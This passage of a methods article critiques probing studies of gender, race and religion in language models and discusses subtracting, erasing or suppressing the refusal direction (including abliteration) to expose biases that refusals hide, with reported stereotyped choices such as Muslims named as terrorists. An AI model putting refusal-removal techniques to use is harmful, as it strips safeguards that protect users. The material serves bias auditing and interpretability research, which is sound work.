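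To find out what the probes had learned, the team asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt but keep its grammar and length. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes' accuracy was at least 98.6 per cent on the original prompts and between 8 and 37 per cent on the cleaned ones.

These figures are easy to misread, and one caption in the paper even describes them as high accuracy. The cleaned prompts are harmless, so the correct label is "benign", and an accuracy of 8 per cent means that the probe flagged 92 per cent of them as malicious. If "malicious" had counted as the correct label, the same figure would mean that the probe labelled 92 per cent of them benign, as it should. A further test confirms that "benign" was the correct label. When GPT-4o reworded the cleaned prompts to remove the phrasing typical of malicious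 ones, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 per cent, and Wang and colleagues explain that the probes now correctly identified the prompts as benign.

Phrasing may not explain the whole recovery, because some cleaned prompts were probably odd English that the rewording also repaired. The cleaning instructions asked for similar-sounding replacements, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". But other results support the same conclusion. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored 84 to 100 per cent on the original datasets, and the probes flagged 40 to 80 per cent of the harmless XSTest prompts, which contain words like "kill".

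The study's probes of base models were just as accurate on familiar data and failed about as badly on unfamiliar data, so safety training isn't needed to produce this error. The study did not control for refusal, for example by separating the prompts that the models refused from those they answered.

When asked directly, three of the models also classified the prompts with at least 96.5 per cent accuracy, so they could evidently distinguish harmful from harmless requests. The probes, however, had learned an easier cue. Probes can do better, as in *Structured but Silent* (2026), where probes that predicted which capabilities a request required beat a word-counting classifier by 12 to 23 percentage points on requests with deliberately misleading wording.

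### Probing studies of gender and race

The same question arises for probes trained on identity cues. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, built a gender direction without using any names. They took nine pairs of gendered words, such as "she" and "he", swapped them within Wikipedia sentences, and found the main direction along which the activations of the paired words differed. Then they calculated where each of 470 first names fell along it. A classifier given only this position predicted the usual gender of names it had not trained on with 68 to 81 per cent accuracy, depending on the model. With a random direction, accuracy was 47 to 56 per cent.

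This is a fairly demanding test, because the direction came from words other than the names. But the direction also picks up information about occupation. When a sentence gave the person a mostly female occupation, the activation at the next mention of the name moved towards the female end, and a mostly male occupation moved it the other way. Comparing one name in a sentence about a nurse with another in a sentence about a pastor would therefore partly measure the difference between the occupations.

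Three of the four models were tuned, but the fourth, the base model OLMo 7B, gave the highest accuracy, so a gender direction doesn't depend on tuning. However, An and colleagues did not compare a base model with its own tuned version or control for refusal. When they asked a model whether a name was male or female, they compared only the probabilities of those two words, so they would have recorded a gender even if the model was about to decline the question.

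In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) compared two gender cues in the tuned model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. GPT-4 rewrote real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles. One style had more hedges such as "maybe", more tag questions and more uses of "we", which linguists have found more often in women's language. The other was more direct. Each request also included an instruction to sign off with a common male or female name. Probes identified the style with up to 98.8 per cent accuracy and the gender of the name with up to 71.7 per cent.

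Averaging alone could produce much of the gap between the style probe and the name probe. The probes used activations averaged over the whole prompt, and the style affects words throughout, while the name takes up only a few tokens at the end. The gap therefore doesn't establish that the model represents gendered style more strongly than the gender of a name. The style probe may be detecting the words GPT-4 inserted to distinguish the two styles rather than gender. Puzzlingly, it performed at chance on the embeddings, although averaged embeddings should reveal whether a prompt contains "maybe" or "we". The study included no probes on a base model and no control for refusal, though requests for work emails probably trigger few refusals.

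Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, tested three tuned Qwen models for gender bias, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each question offered a stereotyped answer, the opposite answer and "unknown", which was always correct. The probes used activations at the answer token to predict which of the three the model had chosen. They therefore detected a choice the model had already made rather than what it represents about men and women.

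Accuracy is a poor measure here because the models chose "unknown" so often. On the BBQ bias test, one probe correctly predicted Qwen 7B's choice 91.8 per cent of the time, but the model chose "unknown" on 98.4 per cent of the same questions, so guessing "unknown" every time would have been more accurate. Reasoning generally made the probes less accurate in two models and more accurate in the third, but these accuracies are hard to compare because reasoning also changed how often the models chose "unknown".

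Pearman and colleagues did not probe a base model or control for refusal. This matters because "unknown" is the cautious answer, so a probe that separates it from the other two may be detecting caution. They also took the most probable of the three answers as the model's response, which would hide an outright refusal.

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, give the clearest example of a misleading cue. They trained race probes on clinical notes that either stated a patient's race or only hinted at it through a language or country. To interpret each probe, they checked which words its direction made most likely. For White patients, the direction learned from hints promoted words such as "Russia" and "Moscow" in all three models, because Russian was the most frequent language among White patients in the data. The probe's accuracy alone would not have shown this link to Russia.

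Hu and colleagues used only tuned models and did not measure refusal. This is a bigger problem for their other dataset, of toxic statements about minorities. The probes identified the group in these statements about 75 per cent of the time, but such statements can trigger a refusal signal that may be stronger for some groups than for others.

### Training on random labels

A probe can also succeed by memorising which words belong to which class. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Then they gave every word a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared, and trained the same kind of probe on these labels. The labels have no connection with grammar, so the probe has to memorise them. The difference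 between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real labels and 71.2 per cent on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the neural network could have achieved nearly all of its accuracy by memorising words.

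In an identity-word experiment, the researcher would randomly divide the identity words and their matched neutral words into two classes and retrain the probe to predict those classes. If the probe is almost as accurate as before, it can recognise each word individually, and its original accuracy is no evidence that it found anything the identity words share. Even a linear probe will probably fail this check if the experiment uses only a dozen words.

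Low selectivity is a reason for doubt, but it doesn't prove that the probe found nothing. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the ideal model for a random-label task would only memorise, so the task hardly resembles real language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method ranked worst of those compared on selectivity but best on the paper's other tests.

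A variation on this control can test for a refusal signal. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used labels that partly depended on a token's position in a chain of reasoning. It shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position, so the control probe could use position but nothing else. All 50 main probes beat this control. A researcher could likewise shuffle the group labels only among sentences with similar refusal scores. If the probe does no better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, its accuracy probably comes from the refusal signal.

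### Comparing the probe with the words alone

A word-only baseline is a classifier that uses the text but none of the model's activations. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared one with probes that Chen and colleagues had trained to identify a user's age, gender, education and social class from conversations with Llama 2. The probes were 94 to 98 per cent accurate, and the baseline, which counted words and letter sequences, was 92 to 98 per cent accurate. Language models had role-played the conversations with instructions to portray a certain kind of user, so a classifier could predict the user's attributes from the words alone. Garg points out that the model may still represent its user, but these accuracies can't establish that it does.

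To measure what a probe adds, Garg divides its advantage over the baseline by the largest advantage it could have had:

share recovered = (probe − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

Probes for whether a statement is true do well on this measure. After training on comparisons of numbers, they classified Spanish translations with 97 per cent accuracy, while the word-only classifier scored 49 per cent. The share recovered is 0.48 ÷ 0.51, or 0.94. When the baseline is close to 1, a difference of one or two percentage points changes this share a lot, so comparing the two accuracies directly is better.

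Probes give much weaker results on real conversations than on role-played ones. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, trained probes on conversations whose users had reported their own age, gender, ethnicity and other characteristics. No user appeared in both the training and the test data. Even with two equally common groups, the best scores were only around 70 out of 100, compared with about 50 for guessing. These scores may partly reflect topic, since women and non-binary users talked more about gender and LGBTQ+ identity, and younger users talked more about looking for work.

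Neplenbroek and colleagues probed only tuned models and did not control for refusal in the probing. When they asked another model, Kimi K2.6, to guess the users' characteristics, it refused for 530 of 8,011 conversations, mostly on controversial topics. The reported scores exclude these conversations.

A word-only classifier will trivially identify the group if the sentence contains the word "Muslim", so deleting the identity word first makes the test more useful. If the classifier can still identify the group, the rest of the sentence reveals it, and the probe may be using the same clues. This can't happen if every identity word appears in the same set of sentences.

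A second baseline should use only the refusal score. If that single number separates the groups nearly as well as the full activation does, the researcher has no good evidence that the probe detects identity.

### New sentences, new groups, names and the base model

An ordinary test splits sentences at random between training and test data, so the same template can appear in both, once with "Muslim" and once with "Catholic", and so can the same group word. Holding out whole templates tests whether the probe depends on particular sentences. If accuracy drops sharply on new templates, the probe had learned the topic or grammar of the training templates. Holding out whole groups tests whether the probe has learned something the groups have in common. If it recognises only the groups in its training data, it has memorised words. If it recognises some new groups but not others, it is probably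 using a cue that the others lack.

Replacing labels with names removes the label and much of the caution attached to it. A probe trained on "Black" and "White" may have learned to separate two colours, as the race-versus-colour patching experiments suggest, and it would then fail on names. Names have to be chosen carefully because people from different groups share many of them. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) used a language model's embeddings to rank names by how much closer they lay to phrases for one ethnic group than to phrases for any other, and kept 40 names for each of five groups. A researcher who does this with the model she is probing will select names that the probe is likely to classify correctly.

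A probe's failure on names is harder to interpret than its failure on new sentences, because the model may not associate a name with the group and because names also suggest social class. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) makes the point about class and concludes that labels and names are not interchangeable.

The final control is to train the probe in the base model and test it in the tuned one, with the same plain text in both. Tuning can shift all activations together, so the researcher should first subtract each model's average activation. If the probe still works, it relies on something the model learned before tuning, as Du and colleagues' truthfulness probes did. The probe could still be reading topic or tone rather than identity. If the probe fails but one trained in the tuned model succeeds, tuning has either changed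 how the model represents the groups or added a new signal such as caution.

### A probe that passes the ordinary test

In this invented example, a researcher wants to know whether a tuned model has a general representation of religious identity. She puts six religious words and six matched neutral words into the same 50 sentence templates, which gives 600 examples, and trains a linear probe to separate the religious words from the neutral ones. The probe scores 97 per cent in an ordinary test and 95 per cent on new templates.

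When she assigns the 12 words to two classes at random, the probe still scores 96 per cent. The selectivity is 1 point, so the probe may just be identifying individual words. She therefore leaves out one religious word and its neutral partner at a time, trains the probe on the other ten words and tests it on the missing pair. She also subtracts each neutral word's refusal score from its religious partner's, using the relative scale on which the average harmless request scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 1.

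| Religious word left out | Sentences the probe labels religious | Refusal score above partner |
|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 92% | 0.30 |
| Jewish | 90% | 0.27 |
| Sikh | 48% | 0.12 |
| Taoist | 16% | 0.03 |
| Lutheran | 12% | 0.02 |
| Quaker | 10% | 0.01 |

The probe correctly labels 94 per cent of the sentences with neutral words, so its overall accuracy is 69 per cent. On its own, that figure would look like a modest success. The table shows that the probe recognises a new religious word only if the word carries a refusal signal. It could classify "Quaker" in the ordinary test because it had seen that word in training.

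Rarity, rather than caution, could explain the result, since the model may represent "Taoist" and "Quaker" less clearly than the more common "Muslim". She repeats the test in the base model, where the probe recognises all six words at least 84 per cent of the time, so rarity doesn't prevent the base model from representing them as religious. She then applies the base model's probes to the tuned model. If probes trained without "Taoist" still recognise it there, the tuned model has kept the general representation, and her original probe was relying on caution. If they don't, tuning may have weakened the representation.

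The test has only six religious words, and the 50 sentences for each word are not 50 independent tests of whether the probe generalises to new groups. A probe with an even chance of getting each word mostly right would succeed on all six by luck once in 64 attempts. A similar experiment needs more words to detect anything less than near-complete success.

### Information the model contains but does not use

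A probe that passes all of these tests shows that the activations contain information about identity, but the model may not use it. Information from a word's embedding can remain in the activations even if no later step uses it.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and the second is 1 for Muslim and 0 for Catholic. A later layer computes the model's answer as

answer = 3 × first number + 0 × second number

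A probe can read the religion from the second number with perfect accuracy, but changing that number has no effect on the answer.

Van Koevering and Field conclude that a model encodes the gender of a sign-off name but doesn't use it in writing. Their probes could often identify the gender, yet the name had virtually no effect on the length, complexity or style of the replies. They may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds because they ran the probes on Llama, while the replies seem to have come from GPT-4, their default model for such tests.

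Hu and colleagues compared how active neurons in Llama were with how much they influenced its answers. When clinical notes only hinted at a patient's race, the model wrongly labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. The neurons that matched the probe for indirect hints of Asian identity were more active than those that matched the probe for direct mentions, but reversing the direct-mention neurons changed the wrong answers more.

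The gender direction that An and colleagues found was only partly related to the models' behaviour. For each of 28 occupations, they measured how closely a name's position on the direction tracked the probability the model gave to that occupation. They compared this with how much the model's accuracy depended on the name's gender. The two measures correlated at 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral. The first measure did not detect the bias in the results for nurses and journalists, and it falsely indicated one for physicians and accountants.

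Activation patching can test whether a model uses what a probe detects. The researcher takes two prompts that differ in the identity word and swaps only the component of their activations along the probe's direction. As a control, the researcher repeats the swap along random directions. If the answer changes only when the swap is along the probe's direction, the model uses something along that direction. It could still be using caution rather than identity, because a refusal signal also affects answers.

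## Removing the refusal signal and measuring again

Researchers can separate identity from caution most directly by subtracting the refusal signal from their saved activations and repeating the analysis. If the difference between the identity word and its neutral partner remains, the refusal signal can't account for all of it. If the difference disappears, either it reflected caution or the subtraction also removed information about identity.

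### Subtracting the signal from saved activations

For a saved activation *h* and a refusal direction *r̂* of length 1, the corrected activation is

*h′* = *h* − (*h* · *r̂*) *r̂*

The dot product *h* · *r̂* is the activation's score on the refusal direction. The formula subtracts that multiple of *r̂* from the activation, so every corrected activation scores zero and the part perpendicular to *r̂* stays the same.

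In the earlier two-number example, *r̂* was (0.6, 0.8), the prompt with the identity word gave the activation (4, 4), and the one with the neutral word gave (3, 3). These activations are 1.41 apart. After the subtraction they become (0.64, −0.48) and (0.48, −0.36), which are 0.2 apart, so about 98 per cent of the squared difference between the original activations was along the refusal direction.

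The refusal direction has to come from the same layer and token as the saved activations. The researcher also has to retrain any probe from scratch, because the old one may depend on the direction she removed. The correction applies only to the layer where she makes it. By layer 20, a refusal signal from layer 15 may have changed other parts of the activation, and subtracting one direction at layer 20 doesn't undo those changes.

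### Removing too much or too little

Suppose the first refusal direction, *r̂*, is (0.8, 0.6), and a researcher compares two identity words with their neutral partners. Word X adds only information about a group, which the model stores along (1, 0). Word Y adds only caution, but some of it lies along a second refusal direction, (0.6, −0.8), at a right angle to *r̂*.

| | Word X | Word Y |
|---|---|---|
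| Difference from the neutral word | (5, 0) | (5.8, 0.6) |
| Size of the difference | 5 | 5.83 |
| Score on the refusal direction | 4 | 5 |
| Difference after subtraction | (1.8, −2.4) | (1.8, −2.4) |
| Size after subtraction | 3 | 3 |

The subtraction shrinks X's real identity effect from 5 to 3, even though X added no caution. It removes too little from Y, whose remaining 3 is all caution. Both words end up at 3, so the researcher can't tell from the corrected data whether she has found identity or caution.

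How much of an identity effect the subtraction removes depends on the cosine similarity between the identity direction and the refusal direction:

share of the squared effect removed = cosine²

For X, removing the refusal signal removes 0.8², or 64 per cent, of the squared effect. Some overlap is likely at the generation boundary, where chance alone can produce a similarity of about 0.41 in OLMo-3 7B, enough to remove 17 per cent of the squared effect. The overlap may also be more than chance, since *Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering* reports an apparent relationship between bias and refusal in the steered model's responses. A researcher can estimate the overlap by building an identity direction in the base model, where the refusal signal is usually weaker, and comparing it with the tuned model's refusal direction.

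If a probe is trained to separate refused identity sentences from answered ones, removing its direction can easily remove something other than the refusal signal. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) trained probes to detect a concept that a model's activations did not contain. The probes scored about 50 per cent when the concept was unrelated to the model's main task, but their accuracy rose as the two became more correlated, because they were detecting features of the task. Likewise, if a model refuses sentences about Muslims more often than others, a refusal probe could be detecting religion.

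### Adjusting for the refusal score

The researcher can also leave the activations alone and include the refusal score in a regression:

outcome = *a* + *b* × identity + *c* × refusal score + error

Here "identity" is 1 for the identity word and 0 for the neutral word. The outcome can be a probe's score, the probability of a stereotyped answer or any other number she has measured. The adjusted identity effect is *b*, which she compares with the raw difference between the words:

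*b* = raw difference − *c* × difference in refusal score

Suppose the identity word raises a probe's score by 2.0 and the refusal score by 0.3. Suppose also that, among sentences with the same word, the probe's score is 4 higher for each extra unit of refusal score. The adjusted effect is 2.0 − 4 × 0.3 = 0.8, so caution could account for the other 1.2, or 60 per cent of the raw difference.

This method adjusts for anything that rises and falls with the refusal score, including changes in other directions that a simple subtraction would miss. But the sentences with the identity word and those with the neutral word must overlap in refusal score. If every identity-word sentence scores higher than every neutral-word sentence, the regression has to extrapolate to scores that never occur. Noise in the refusal score also makes *c* too small, so the adjustment removes too little.

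Neither method can handle caution that the association itself causes. If a model becomes cautious about a sentence because the model links the group with violence, holding caution constant removes part of that link from the measurement. The adjusted effect is then only the part of the difference that has nothing to do with caution.

### Erasing several directions at once

Joad and colleagues are among those who found evidence of several refusal directions, and these usually overlap. Subtracting the component along each one separately would remove their shared part more than once. The researcher can first replace them with perpendicular directions *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on that cover the same space:

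*h′* = *h* − (*h* · *q*₁) *q*₁ − (*h* · *q*₂) *q*₂ − …

Another option is a formula that Belrose and colleagues introduced in *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure. It starts from labelled examples, which here could be requests marked "weapons", "fraud", "hate speech" or "harmless". Belrose and colleagues proved that no linear classifier can predict the labels better than a constant guess if, and only if, the average activation is the same for every label. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

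*h′* = *h* − *W*⁺*PW*(*h* − average)

*W* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, *P* picks out the part that correlates with the labels, and *W*⁺ reverses the rescaling. With *k* labels, the formula removes at most *k* − 1 dimensions. It removed 17 dimensions to erase information about 18 parts of speech from the language model BERT. An older method, which repeatedly trains a classifier and deletes the direction it uses, removed 360 dimensions and still left some of the information behind.

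With only two labels, harmful and harmless, LEACE removes the same direction as plain subtraction. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) proved in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that the choice between two methods that remove the same direction makes no difference to a retrained linear probe, provided that the probe has a unique best fit and no penalty on large weights. Identity-word experiments rarely meet these conditions, because they tend to have thousands of numbers per activation and only hundreds of sentences. The choice also matters when a researcher compares distances between activations or feeds the edited activations back into the model.

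LEACE guarantees equal averages only on the data used to fit it, and it protects only against linear classifiers. A researcher who fits it on requests about weapons and fraud has no guarantee that it will remove all the caution from sentences about religion. She could fit it on the identity sentences instead, but *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two attributes are associated, erasing one across a whole dataset must either destroy the linear signal for the other or leave some of the erased attribute readable within at least one group.

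Suppose, for example, that the identity word appears in 80 per cent of the cautious sentences and 20 per cent of the others, and adds 1 to some number in the activation. That number then averages 0.8 in cautious sentences and 0.2 in the rest. Erasing caution means closing this gap of 0.6, even though the identity word produced all of it. Holstege and colleagues designed a method to protect a wanted signal during erasure, but it faces the same dilemma because the proof also applies to it.

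He and colleagues address this by erasing only the differences within each group, which here would be the differences between cautious and other sentences that contain the same word. They tested the method on image models, including some that read chest X-rays. In the X-ray data, 88 per cent of images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of images without one. LEACE made the models worse at detecting collapsed lungs, but the tubes remained detectable among images with the same diagnosis. Erasing only the differences within each diagnosis recovered most of the lost performance and left the tubes about as detectable as LEACE did. To use this approach, an identity-word experiment would need plenty of cautious and ordinary sentences for every word.

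### Controls for the correction

Almost any edit to an activation can weaken an effect, so the researcher needs to repeat the correction with as many random directions as there are refusal directions. Belrose and colleagues ran this kind of control when they erased part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and stayed at 0.69 with random directions. A cruder erasure method raised it to 3.24, so someone who used only that method would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

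Random directions of equal length may still be too weak a control. Zhang and colleagues therefore also strengthened the random directions until they disturbed a model's output on harmless prompts as much as the refusal direction did. This took 1.7 to 4.7 times the original strength, and the random directions still affected refusal less in all eight models. For saved activations, a comparable control is to remove directions built from random halves of the harmless requests.

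A second control repeats the correction with a refusal direction built from requests that mention no social group. If the identity effect disappears only when the requests used to build the direction include hateful ones, the correction has probably removed information about the group names rather than the refusal signal.

The researcher should also run an unrelated test on the corrected activations, such as a probe for whether a noun is singular or plural. The probe's accuracy should barely change. She should also check that the correction worked by confirming that new harmful and harmless requests have become harder to tell apart.

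### Suppressing refusal in ten models

*Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) suppressed refusal while models were running to see what they would have said if they had not refused. Editing saved activations can't reveal this. The paper's 4,800 questions combine 30 descriptions of a person, 16 categories of people and 10 wordings. Each question lists ten groups from one category, such as religion or nationality, in random order, and asks which is most likely to fit the description. Ten of the descriptions are positive ("a promotable employee"), ten are negative ("a healthcare scammer") and ten are neutral ("a person who drinks water").

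They tested ten tuned models from three families and recorded the share of questions that each answered by naming exactly one group:

| Model | Normal | Refusal suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 17.8% | 99.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.4% | 97.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.3% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 2B | 60.1% | 98.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 48.7% | 98.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 27.5% | 99.0% |
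| Qwen 14B | 12.9% | 94.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.0% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 85.9% | 99.4% |

These rates overstate how readily the models answered, because a question counts as answered if any one of repeated attempts succeeds. With 20 independent attempts, a model that answers each question 10 per cent of the time would be counted as answering 88 per cent of the questions. The rates in the "Normal" column are low even by this lenient measure. Qwen 14B refused or failed to give a valid answer on every attempt for 87 per cent of the questions.

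The models chose some groups far more often than others. An even split would give each group 10 per cent of the answers. Llama 3.1 8B chose Muslims as the most likely terrorists 90 per cent of the time and Black people as the most likely reoffenders 56 per cent of the time. Llama 3 8B chose Russians as the most likely crime bosses 97 per cent of the time. Every model's choices differed from an even split by more than chance would explain. The degree of bias was not clearly related to a model's size or version.

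Himelstein and colleagues call these preferences "silenced biases" because refusals normally hide them. The name fits Qwen 14B and the Llama 2 models better than Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 supplied several of the most striking examples, but it already answered 92 per cent of the questions without suppression. Its answers about terrorism may have come from the 8 per cent it didn't otherwise answer, but the overall rates can't confirm this. When a model answers with and without suppression, researchers can compare its answers. If Llama 3.1 picks the same groups for the same questions both times, the suppression probably didn't create the preference.

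### Whether suppression adds a bias of its own

Himelstein and colleagues argue that their method only uncovers preferences. Unlike the interventions that made race more prominent in Llama 3, it isn't meant to add information about groups. They support the claim with three checks, none of which compares the refusal direction with random directions of equal size.

In the first check, Llama 3.1 8B classified all the sampled requests used to compute the refusal direction as free of social bias. This is the right precaution, but it only tested for bias, so a request that mentioned a group neutrally could have passed. The direction can also overlap with identity even if no request mentions a group, as word X illustrates, because the overlap depends on how the model arranges its activations.

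The second check used BBQ, which has 58,492 questions according to *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026). Himelstein and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B's bias scores on the ambiguous questions with and without suppression. The scores changed little, from −1.15 to −0.48 for race and from 15.51 to 15.13 for appearance. This is unsurprising, because suppression had little effect on the answers. The share of questions on which the model abstained fell only from 73 to 69 per cent. "Unknown" is the correct answer to these questions, so a model can choose it without refusing.

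When the researchers removed the "unknown" option, the normal model still declined 69 per cent of the questions, while the suppressed model declined only 37 per cent. The suppressed model now gave more extremely biased answers. Himelstein and colleagues interpret this as suppression revealing hidden bias. We would equally expect this result if suppression had introduced some of the bias, so the check is least informative where the method changes the most answers.

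For the third check, they paired questions that Llama 2 7B had refused with possible answers. They labelled an answer "biased" if the model preferred it when the refusal signal was suppressed, and "unbiased" otherwise. They then ran the pairs through the normal model, and the activations formed clearly separate clusters. They interpret this as evidence that the preferences already existed.

The labels make this evidence much weaker. They came from the suppressed model's choices, so answers labelled "biased" would mostly name the groups it favoured, and answers labelled "unbiased" would name others. Activations for "Muslim" and "Buddhist" differ regardless of bias, because the words differ. The clusters were most distinct in the first layer, where activations still mostly reflect individual words. A fair control would label random groups as "biased" and check whether the clusters separate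 just as well.

A comparison of ten refusal directions, each built from a different random sample of harmful requests, gives the method better support. The answers under any two directions agreed closely, with a similarity of at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two runs of a prompt-based method for bypassing refusals produced much less consistent preferences. However, each sample contained 128 requests from the same pool of 256, so any two samples would share about half their requests. Close agreement rules out much of the random error but not a bias common to all ten directions.

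A study of stock predictions suggests that removing refusal can have side effects. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two models with versions of them whose refusal direction had been permanently removed. The models made 21,600 predictions about whether shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall, and none refused the task. The altered Gemma model predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the altered Qwen model 7.4 points more often. Compared with the originals, the altered Gemma model was also slightly less confident, while the altered Qwen model was more confident.

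Permanently removing the refusal signal differs from temporarily suppressing it, and none of Fafuła's four models had a random change of equal size. Still, a method that can make a model more optimistic about share prices could also change which nationality it picks as a good employee, which is a strong reason to include an unrelated task in any such experiment.

### Whether a forced choice creates the preference

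This benchmark requires a model to name a race even for questions such as which race is likeliest to sleep at night, so the answer may reflect a habit of picking certain options. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a tuned model asked for a random whole number from 1 to 10 gave 7 in 97 per cent of 200 attempts. Llama 3's choice of Russians as crime bosses is equally lopsided, but that alone does not show prejudice.

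Tuning seems to strengthen such habits, since *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found that base models choose numbers more evenly than tuned ones. The study tested only numbers, so the habit may be weaker for group names. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) treats repeated choices as evidence of bias, because models that claimed to choose between groups at random often kept favouring the same one. Repetition shows that the choice isn't random, but models also choose the number 7 repeatedly, so the researcher needs further evidence that the preference is about the group.

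The neutral descriptions provide a baseline, because they have no obvious link to any group. Qwen2.5 7B chose "White" as the race likeliest to sleep at night 83 per cent of the time. Shuffling the options rules out a preference for a position in the list. The model may treat White people as the default kind of person, which would be a different sort of bias, or it may favour the word itself. Either way, if it also chose "White" 83 per cent of the time for a positive description, that would not show whether it rates White people more highly than other groups.

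The researcher should therefore subtract the neutral share from the share for each charged description:

preference = share for the charged description − average share for neutral descriptions

If a model chose Muslims for 90 per cent of the questions about terrorists and 8 per cent of the neutral ones, a habit of choosing Muslims whatever the question could hardly explain the 82-point difference. Himelstein and colleagues instead measure bias as the distance from an even split. Their benchmark also has categories of invented words and of labels such as "Person A" and "Person B", to which no stereotype applies. If a model's choices among these are as uneven as its choices among religions, the unevenness alone is not evidence of prejudice.

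Some of the reported choices match familiar stereotypes in ways that a fixed habit wouldn't explain. For example, Llama 3.1 8B picked Muslims for terrorism and Americans as strong job candidates. At least some of these associations probably exist in the models, but their strength is much less certain. If a model always writes its most probable answer, and it gives one group a probability of 12 per cent and the other nine about 9.8 per cent each, it will choose the first group every time. Recording the probabilities of all ten names would distinguish this slight lean from a near-certain association.

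Preferences also appear without any change to a model's activations. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), safety-trained models refused 16.1 per cent of prompts that asked them to make a decision about people, and chose the stereotyped option in nearly all the rest. This supports the claim that refusals hide only part of a model's bias, and that audits miss this part when they discard refusals. The prompt format again made a large difference. GPT-5.4-mini always chose the stereotype when it answered the decision prompts, but its score fell to 0.574 when it completed sentences about the same groups.

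Work on other kinds of preference suggests the same. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* found in 2024 that forcing a multiple-choice answer substantially changed models' responses to political statements, although *GYROval* (2026) notes that studies disagree about the direction of such effects. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". The models gave one of these two answers between 48 and 100 per cent of the time, and a forced choice would have recorded a preference in each of those cases.

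An eleventh option, such as "no group is more likely", would therefore be a simple improvement to the benchmark. If a model with refusal suppressed still chose Muslims over that option, the evidence for the association would be much stronger. However, models tend to avoid such options even when they are right. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), four models never chose "none of the above" when one of the other answers was correct. When none was correct, three of them chose it only 56 to 61 per cent of the time, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet chose it 3 per cent of the time. A model that picks the eleventh option therefore probably has no strong preference, but one that names a group may be doing so only because the question asks for a name.

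## A worked experiment from word list to verdict

In this invented study, a researcher wants to know whether a tuned model associates group A with threat more strongly than it does group B. The study's numbers are also invented, but numbers credited to a named paper are real.

### Fixing the design and the predictions

She writes 50 scenarios, such as a new neighbour moving in or a passenger boarding a train, with four sentences for each. Every sentence has a slot for group A's name, group B's name or one of their matched neutral words. For each version, she records the probability the model gives to a threatening next word, such as "uneasy", and to a harmless one, such as "relaxed", and calculates

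score = ln(P(threatening) ÷ P(harmless))

A group's association score is the score with its name minus the score with its neutral words. If "uneasy" is twice as likely as "relaxed" after group A's name, and the two are equally likely after the neutral words, the association score is ln 2 − ln 1 = 0.69. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends using such probabilities where possible because, unlike sampled answers, they don't vary from run to run.

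She decides that a difference of 0.20 between the groups is the smallest that would matter. It would make the odds of the threatening word about 22 per cent higher. In a pilot with other groups, her key comparison had a standard deviation of 0.5 between scenarios. With Miller's formula, she works out how many scenarios would give her an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.20:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5² ÷ 0.20² = 49

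Before running the experiment, she also writes down her rules for reaching a verdict. In these rules, a gap is group A's association score minus group B's.

- The results support a targeted association if there is a gap in the base model, and a gap in the tuned model after she removes the refusal signal.
- They support the refusal signal as an explanation if the gap is larger in the tuned model than in the base model, and removing the signal shrinks it.
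- Each of these four quantities counts only if its 95 per cent interval lies above zero. If all four do, the verdict is "both".
- She rules out an explanation only if the 90 per cent intervals for both its quantities lie between −0.20 and 0.20.
- Any other result is undecided.

### The results

The table shows refusal and association scores as differences from the neutral words' scores. The refusal scale runs from 0 for harmless requests to 1 for harmful ones.

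| Invented results | Group A | Group B | A − B (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals by the tuned model, of 200 chat prompts | 12 (6%) | 4 (2%) | 4 points (1 to 7) |
| Refusal score at the word, tuned model | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
| Refusal score at the generation boundary, tuned model | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.17 (0.11 to 0.23) |
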